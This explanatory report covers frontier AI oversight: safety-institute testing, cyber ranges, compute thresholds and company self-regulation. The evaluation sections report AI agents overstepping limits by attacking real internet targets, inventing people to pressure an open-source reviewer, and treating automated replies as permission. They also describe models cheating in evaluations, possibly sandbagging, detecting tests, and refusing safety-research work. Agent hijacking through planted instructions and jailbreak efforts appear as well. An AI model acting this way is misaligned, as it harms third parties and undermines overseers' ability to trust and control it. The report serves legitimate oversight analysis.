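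In safeguard tests, by contrast, the filters stay on and skilled testers try to get forbidden help out of the model. Over several generations of models, the time they needed to find a method that worked for all kinds of forbidden request rose from minutes to several hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed for certain kinds of request between two models released six months apart. But the testers found weaknesses in every system they examined. Such safeguards make misuse harder, though several hours of work is not much of an obstacle to a serious criminal.

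Newer tests examine whether a model *will* misbehave when it has the chance, which is harder to establish than whether it can. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two Anthropic models, one of them an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to engage with safety research.

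Testers give their findings to the developer, who can fix any problems. There is no fixed timetable for publishing the findings. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, so early customers chose the model without seeing them.

### From a planted weakness to a hardened network

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

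In May, a newer version of Mythos solved both ranges, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts on The Last Ones, while Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports three.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
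| The Last Ones (April) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (April–May) | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May) | Newer Claude Mythos | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (May) | Newer Claude Mythos | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (published December) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (published December) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy (published December) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

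With only ten attempts, three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The change from no model finishing to several finishing is much harder to explain by luck.

The larger objection was that these networks were easy targets, with known weaknesses, no defenders and no penalty for a model that set off an alarm. AISI acknowledged in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a related argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and was launched without leading to catastrophe.

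AISI responded by spending five months building Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps. The test network belongs to a fictional research company and has serious protections and no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Two OpenAI models did. The median run by one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took a little over five.

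The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a bigger budget or a human helper could improve it. But some of the conditions favoured the models. A router error let them reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, one Windows protection was off, and no security team was watching. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most real organisations. The NCSC thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British organisations unaided, but it did not read the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened company.

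### The 122 runs of July

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's test systems. Within about an hour, the institute had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had been comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. They had given the agents live internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

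In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are less informative than they look, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which could have spread it to the project's users. The agent invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed contributions, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert human, not a technical barrier.

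The test was partly to blame, because in a number of runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain which uses of the open internet were allowed. But in some runs, an agent behaved the same way even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

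AISI also admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It promised live monitoring and tighter network controls, and planned an outside review by the non-profit METR. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

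### GPT-6 Astra before its release

AISI based a simulation on the July incident, in which a model could attempt the same kind of attack on open-source software. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with the cyber filters off. The model completed an attack outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, complete attacks became less frequent but still happened occasionally.

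GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is some improvement, because a person might have answered no, but it is a small one if the model treats any reply as approval.

OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite trend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and it calls Astra the better aligned model. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra's misbehaviour fell from 55.4% to zero in one test OpenAI designed to elicit it, but only two- or threefold in realistic work. The post argues that this is because OpenAI trained away particular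 failures without fixing their cause.

Both sets of figures could be right. OpenAI sampled ordinary coding work, where few tasks give a model any reason to attack a stranger's software, while AISI built a situation that did. A model can behave better on ordinary tasks and worse when a forbidden approach is the most promising one. Without tests like AISI's, OpenAI's figures would have been the main public evidence on the question.

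### American and Chinese models at CAISI

CAISI did most of its early work jointly. It and the UK institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024. Since 2025, its best-known evaluations have been of Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without the developer's permission. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models trailed leading American ones. It also found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

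CAISI is part of a department that promotes American AI and has an interest in finding that rival models lag, so corroboration from Britain's AISI is useful. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and placed it behind the leading American closed models. AISI separately found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. AISI's result therefore supports CAISI's finding that American models lead, but suggests that the lead is smaller than CAISI found.

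### Has a finding ever changed a product?

The best-documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. In July 2025 CAISI's testers found two previously unknown flaws in it. At first they thought nobody could exploit the flaws because other protections blocked them. Then they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to take over the computer session and act as the user on other websites. OpenAI says this work and joint testing of its safeguards against biological misuse led to real security improvements.

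The company benefits from appearing cooperative, but its account describes an embarrassing failure in detail, which makes it more credible than general praise for a partnership. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so users had already been exposed to the flaws it found.

No institute's findings delayed or cancelled a launch in any of these published cases. Even the Commerce letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 reportedly relied on a discovery by Amazon.

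The findings have had more effect on people who don't build models than on those who do. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Shortly before, AISI had briefed Burnham in a letter, which it then published at his request. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026), the institute said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but thought that capabilities could outrun human oversight on the current course. The institute cannot delay a launch, but it had enough influence to persuade the prime minister to make AI the theme of a G20 presidency.

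### When the model knows it is a test

Models increasingly notice signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI names it as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results, and OpenAI acknowledges that it limits the company's own results too. The signs can be hard to remove. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sealed environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

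How much this matters depends on the test. A model that takes over a simulated network is able to do so, whether or not it believed the network was real. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may be underperforming on purpose. Tests of ability can therefore show that a danger exists but cannot rule one out.

Tests of behaviour are more easily distorted by what a model believes about its situation, and the error can go either way. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, while one that thinks nothing is real may behave worse. Someone could dismiss the 29.2% result by arguing that the model knew no real developer would be harmed. The July runs weaken that argument because Mythos 5 was acting against real people. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised this. It may have taken the people for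 part of the exercise, but a model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if it can be wrong about that.

A related problem is cheating, in which a model reaches its goal by going outside the task or breaking the rules. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers who look only at the final score could credit a model with a skill it never used, so they also have to read the transcripts of runs that can last for days.

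### No veto, little time and borrowed access

AISI completed twelve runs of Zero Energy in four days because computers can work in parallel, but it probably needed longer to interpret them, since more than two weeks passed before publication. Short access limits tests of safeguards or behaviour more, because people have to think up new approaches as they go. The institutes can partly make up for this by testing early versions, as AISI did with Claude Opus 4.5, and by continuing to test after release. Longer access would delay the launch, which no developer is required to accept.

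The science of evaluating models is young, as AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy illustrates, and a regulator who blocked a model on the basis of ten runs might well be wrong. Some people therefore defend the institutes' lack of a veto. But the risk of error is a reason to require good evidence before using a veto, and it does little to justify leaving the decision with the company, which has the same ten runs and a launch date to meet.

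The arrangement's weakest point is that access to models depends on developers' goodwill. Developers have reasons to cooperate, because they get free expert testing and a government's involvement reassures customers. The arrangement has also held up better than sceptics expected in 2024, when three of the four companies that had promised access had not yet provided it. AISI can publish an unflattering result about GPT-6 Astra in September and still receive GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

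Voluntary testing works least well for companies with the most to hide. Suppose Brightwater, the invented developer, knows that its model Plover broke out of a test environment in May and expects AISI to find that it tends to do so. Brightwater can offer the model a week after launch, as Google says it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, restrict the tests to biology, or decline altogether. Officials in London and Washington could not use the institutes' agreements to insist on earlier or fuller testing, and if Brightwater had never signed an agreement, the institutes might not know that Plover existed.

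## Do the compute and revenue thresholds catch the right models?

The EU's systemic-risk category starts at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26. Both thresholds cover the expensive flagship models of large companies. They can miss a strong model that took little compute to train, such as R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025.

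### Calculating training compute

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

Suppose Brightwater, the invented developer, has trained two models. Wren has 300 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Plover has 1.7 trillion parameters and was trained on 25.5 trillion tokens, so its training took 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

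The European Commission's guidelines also accept a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Plover trained for 60 days on 50,000 chips, each running at half its peak of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, which also comes to 2.6 × 10^26 operations. An official who doubts one figure can therefore check it against the other. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so a model whose provider reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith could be slightly above the EU threshold.

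Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so P in the formula should count only the parameters used for each token.

| Law | Wren | Plover, if Brightwater's revenue last year was $400 million | Plover, if it was $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California | Not covered | Basic report and incident reports | All duties |
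| New York, from 2027 | Not covered | Lighter duties | All duties |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Not covered | Lighter duties | All duties, but the framework and annual audit only from 2028 |

The states' $500 million revenue test spares start-ups, but a company can train a frontier model with investors' money before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars without a product. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and kept it in-house, it would have to report critical safety incidents to California but would not need a safety framework. It would have to publish a basic transparency report only when it released the model.

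South Korea set its threshold at the American level. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the enforcement decree applies the act's safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of broad, serious effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The science ministry reportedly said at the time that no model, Korean or foreign, met all the conditions. The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

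### How many models pass each threshold

Outsiders can only estimate how many models meet each compute threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* gives a count by the research organisation Epoch AI for 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) covers the two higher thresholds and extrapolates to 2028. A law firm's 2026 article on Mondaq adds projections for 2027 and 2030.

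| Training compute above | Estimated number of models | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 201, and possibly 126 more | None given |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 in April 2025 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 in April 2025; "a handful" in 2026 | About 30 by 2027; 45 to 148 by the end of 2028; over 200 by 2030 |

The ranges for 2028 are 90% confidence intervals, with medians of 165 and 81 models. The counts behind them are uncertain because, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out, most developers of well-known commercial models do not publish their training compute. The paper lists GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is an outside estimate. If that estimate were two and a half times too high, GPT-4 would fall below the EU threshold.

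Open-weight models are easier to check. The Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Meta's published figures of 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens give the same result.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP differs from the number the EU regulates. The Commission treats all versions from one pre-training run as a single model, and providers can argue for an exception. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, from which outsiders could learn which models are covered, but not how much compute their training used.

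### Capability that training compute does not measure

A newer model can be better than its predecessor despite taking less compute to train. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from extra post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. Both models were probably above the EU threshold, so the drop in compute made little difference there. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, though, a company's best model could fall outside rules that apply to an older, weaker one. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, because developers would scale up again as they acquired more chips.

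Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems, does count towards the thresholds. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes six, so Wren uses about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token of practice. It would need about 27 trillion tokens of practice to pass 10^26. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable long before that. DeepSeek said that turning its V3 base model into R1, which reasons step by step, cost about $294,000.

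The compute thresholds do not count computation at the time of use. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens in its median run through the UK institute's hardest simulated network. If Plover used that many, the run would take about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or a millionth of its training compute. A customer who pays for ten times as many tokens may get a much more capable attacker without changing the model's legal status.

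The Commission's guidelines partly cover distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. They exclude the compute used to train the large model but include the compute it uses to generate training data, unless the data is public. Suppose Brightwater trains Finch, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, two trillion of them generated by Plover. Training takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating Plover's tokens takes another 6.8 × 10^24. The total of 9.5 × 10^24 is just under the EU threshold, although Finch has learned from a model trained with 27 times as much compute. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025, explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

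DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. This estimate is based on the company's figures of 37 billion parameters used for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The reinforcement learning that produced R1 from V3 added little compute, yet the California Report listed R1 among its frontier models.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights under a permissive licence. A provider that released a similar model in the EU today would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk. Under the guidelines, this lighter treatment does not apply to models whose licences forbid commercial use or require special permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does.

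### When another company changes the model

California's threshold also counts compute used for later material modifications of a model, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Brightwater therefore cannot keep a model under 10^26 FLOP by calling the last part of its training an update. But if Brightwater published Plover's weights and a small firm fine-tuned them for $500, the firm's model would be over 10^26 FLOP too under a literal reading of the rule. It is unclear whether that would make the firm a frontier developer.

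In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Plover, that threshold is 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. If Brightwater kept Plover's training compute secret, a firm could therefore become responsible for its modified version after using about one twenty-sixth as much compute.

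The Commission set a high threshold so that ordinary fine-tuning would not make someone subject to a provider's duties, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the cases above it as exceptional. This makes sense for a company that adapts a model to answer questions about insurance, but it works badly when someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model. Removing them takes a tiny fraction of the original compute and may increase the danger more than a large, well-intentioned modification would. The guidelines justify the rule on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards, before it publishes the weights.

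### Moving the threshold

The Commission can designate a model like R1 as a systemic-risk model, including after an alert from the scientific panel, which held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026. But the provider's extra duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision, and by then people may have downloaded an open-weight model thousands of times.

The Commission can also change the threshold itself, and governments have pressed it to do so. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold while also giving providers a way to rebut the classification. In an internal note from February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but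 gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk (summarised in LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April it still had not committed to an update, though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

Raising the threshold would exempt weaker models that it now catches, but it would also miss more of the dangerous ones. As companies spend more on training, models that are nowhere near the best pass 10^25, and their providers take on duties meant for leading developers. Better methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a model can become dangerous without passing 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would release Wren from the EU's heavier duties but still leave R1 uncovered. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would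 cover R1, along with many harmless models.

### What could replace compute

A law could instead cover any model that passes a test of dangerous ability. The AI Act already defines its systemic-risk category by capability, and exceeding 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in it. President Trump's voluntary review uses hacking ability as its only criterion. A capability test would cover R1 or Finch if they proved dangerous, whatever the cost of training. But someone would have to test every plausible model to find out which ones the law covers. The developer would have a reason to test half-heartedly, and the result would arrive after training, when thieves could already steal the weights. Tests also go out of date quickly, as the UK institute's failed prediction about its Zero Energy range showed.

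Another option is to regulate companies by how much they spend on developing AI. The FRONTIER Act, pending in Congress, would do this for its two upper tiers. Spending includes failed experiments, practice runs and unreleased models, and a company cannot reduce it by splitting its work among several small models. But a frugal developer could stay below the threshold. The lower of the two spending tiers also requires revenue above $50 million, so that tier would miss a company that had spent billions but had no sales.

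Developers can calculate compute before training and officials can check the arithmetic, which gives it an advantage over both alternatives. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends it as an initial measure for finding models that need closer examination. A low threshold is easier to defend if crossing it only obliges a company to notify an authority and run a few tests. In the EU, crossing the threshold brings the full set of systemic-risk duties, so any dispute about where to set it also concerns who has to carry out long risk assessments.

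The laws also differ in how they combine their criteria. In the EU, a model can enter the systemic-risk category through either compute or designation, so officials can add a model that the compute threshold misses. California applies most of its duties only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests, so the revenue test can only reduce the number of developers covered. A federal blueprint from ARI, an advocacy group, also combines a 10^26 FLOP threshold with a limit to well-resourced developers. Requiring both tests protects small companies from paperwork, but Californian officials cannot add a model like R1 because only the legislature can change the definitions.

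## Who checks what developers say about their own safety?

Developers mostly check their own safety claims. The EU and the three states rely on each covered company to write its own safety framework, then hold it to that text. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists such frameworks among four recurring measures. Outside checks are less common. The EU's Code of Practice normally requires them, Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028, and California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires anyone to hire one.

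### The company's own text as the legal standard

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes it a violation for a developer to fail to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". A developer that skips a test it promised can be penalised even if nobody was hurt and no other law required the test. This lets the state enforce methods that legislators could not have described. For example, a company's engineers know which hacking tests are worth running this year. Once they write those tests into the framework, the attorney general can enforce them without proving that they are the right ones.

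The same arrangement lets a company set low standards for itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that under SB 53 a developer could in effect publish a framework in which it states that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. This is probably slightly exaggerated. The statute defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a court might refuse to accept such a document as a framework. But it would have little basis for rejecting a thin framework that touched on all ten required topics.

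Researchers who graded the published frameworks found that many had little substance. In the 2025 assessment by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, the median score was 18%. Stelling, Yang and colleagues' comparison with a draft of the Code of Practice gave more favourable results, but it looked for relevant passages, and a company can address every subject without writing much of use. Under SB 53, a framework that scores 18% can be lawful. Neither study could establish whether the companies did what they had written.

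California also has no routine way to check whether what developers say about their own safety is true. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and therefore to catch only fairly egregious cases.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2026). But in the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and was treating it as High as a precaution. The company added protections against misuse, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced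 functions.

The dispute was about safeguards to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, the campaign group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for a model with High cyber risk and that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex apparently without them.

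OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests.

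That last admission weakens the reply. When OpenAI was unsure whether the model was dangerous at hacking, it assumed that it was, but when it was unsure how well it could measure autonomy, it accepted the reassuring answer. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The timing of the clarification is also awkward, because OpenAI published it with the model, after deciding to launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

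SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements, not to the duty to comply with the framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not obviously be a defence, although it might lower the penalty, which depends on severity. If the court found the text ambiguous, it would have to decide which side to favour. Courts often interpret unclear contracts against the party that drafted them, but unclear penal rules in the defendant's favour. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies to a framework.

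Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". No authority is known to have acted on the complaint. The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit over the release appears to have been filed by early December 2026.

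### How a company can lawfully promise less

A company can drop a safety commitment it finds inconvenient instead of breaking it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards could not keep up with its models. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

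It is unclear whether SB 53 ever applied to the pledge. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept the scaling policy as a voluntary document. A developer can therefore leave its boldest promises out of the document that is enforceable. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents, but openly announcing a change of policy does not mislead anyone.

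If Brightwater, the invented developer, put a pledge to pause in its statutory framework and then removed it, SB 53 would require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification could simply be that competitors are not pausing, since no official has to approve it. Illinois will apply the same 30-day rule from 2028, according to the National Law Review. California also requires a framework to describe how the company revises it, which makes a modest restraint possible. Brightwater could choose to write that it would weaken a safeguard only after a board vote and a month's public notice, and skipping those steps would then be a violation.

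EU law depends less on what the company's framework says, because Article 55 requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks regardless. A company that has signed the Code must also send an updated framework to the AI Office within five business days. The Office could then object that the weaker version no longer keeps the risk acceptable.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies retreat from their safety commitments. The early frameworks were partly guesswork, and a threshold written in 2023 may turn out to cover harmless abilities. A developer that could never withdraw a commitment would be slow to make one. A pledge to pause alone may also achieve little if a less careful competitor carries on. This last argument is a good defence of Anthropic's change, but it is also a good argument for rules that bind all competitors, because it implies that no company can be expected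 to keep such a promise alone under competitive pressure.

### Five forms of outside checking

Outside checks do more about broken promises than about weak ones. How much they reveal depends on the terms.

| Check | Who pays | What the checker may see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice | Normally the company | The model, with fewer safeguards where a test needs it | The company must weigh the result in its risk assessment, which the AI Office receives |
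| Illinois annual audit, from 2028 | The company | Enough to judge compliance and internal controls | The public and the state receive a summary and a redacted report; the attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Whoever hires the checker, including the company | Whatever the company agrees to | No duty to tell the state; courts may consider the audit |
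| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Normally the company | Whatever the company agrees to, but the report must disclose gaps in access | The company receives the report |
| Embedded evaluators, pledged in September 2026 | No legal rule | Whatever the company agrees to | No legal rule |

Unlike the Code's evaluators, who examine the model, an Illinois auditor examines the company. According to the National Law Review, Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. They must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether it has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. This would be hard to do without confidential records. The company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send both to the state's emergency management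 agency and attorney general.

An audit like this could have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to the internal test results, rather than OpenAI or a campaign group, would have had to decide whether the framework required the missing safeguards. But the decision might have come many months after the launch, and the auditor would not have had to judge whether the framework itself was adequate.

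California has twice declined to make audits compulsory, first with the veto of SB 1047 and then with the cuts to SB 53. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive.

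Earlier versions of California's SB 813 went much further. Under the original plan, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A later draft, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing models.

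The legal presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law greatly reduces both incentives. McNerney called it a landmark in a statement published by the California State Senate, but its success now depends on whether customers, insurers or courts reward companies for an audit. Designated organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and funding, but need not report their findings on any model.

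California's companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law must first register with the same agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists what the audit report must contain, including each deficiency, the evidence behind the results, whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor has to give the report only to the company, so an auditor who discovers that executives ignored their own framework may end up telling only those executives. The act also forbids auditors from retaliating against employees who report the auditor's misconduct, but it adds no such protection for employees who report the client's.

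The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed might learn the most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Someone working inside a company could watch a model during training and question a decision before the launch, while an annual auditor has to reconstruct the decision afterwards. American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks for similar reasons. But those examiners work for the government and have a legal right to inspect the bank's records, whereas an embedded evaluator has only the rights the company grants. No statute prevents the company from ending the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

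### Paid by the company under examination

The most common objection to these checks is that the company usually pays its own examiner and may not rehire a harsh one. Evaluators can also depend on a developer without receiving a fee. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the non-profit METR investigated the agents' behavior. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free API credits for the investigation, according to an article reproduced in the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR used the credits on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

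In METR's defence, free credits are a working tool, not a profit, and people could not have read the agents' records in a reasonable time. Still, a developer that controls the supply of credits can influence how deep an inquiry goes. The choice of model also matters, because a model might overlook misbehaviour that a closely related model was trained to treat as normal. Investigators could reduce that risk by checking a sample themselves or repeating the analysis with another company's model, if the developer allowed its records to be shared outside the company.

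California's new laws allow clients to pay the organisations that check them, but restrict the terms. Under SB 813, a designated organisation may charge reasonable market rates but may not let its fee depend on the result. Under AB 1405, auditors may not review their own work or have financial ties that would impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a responsible role at the client in the work being audited.

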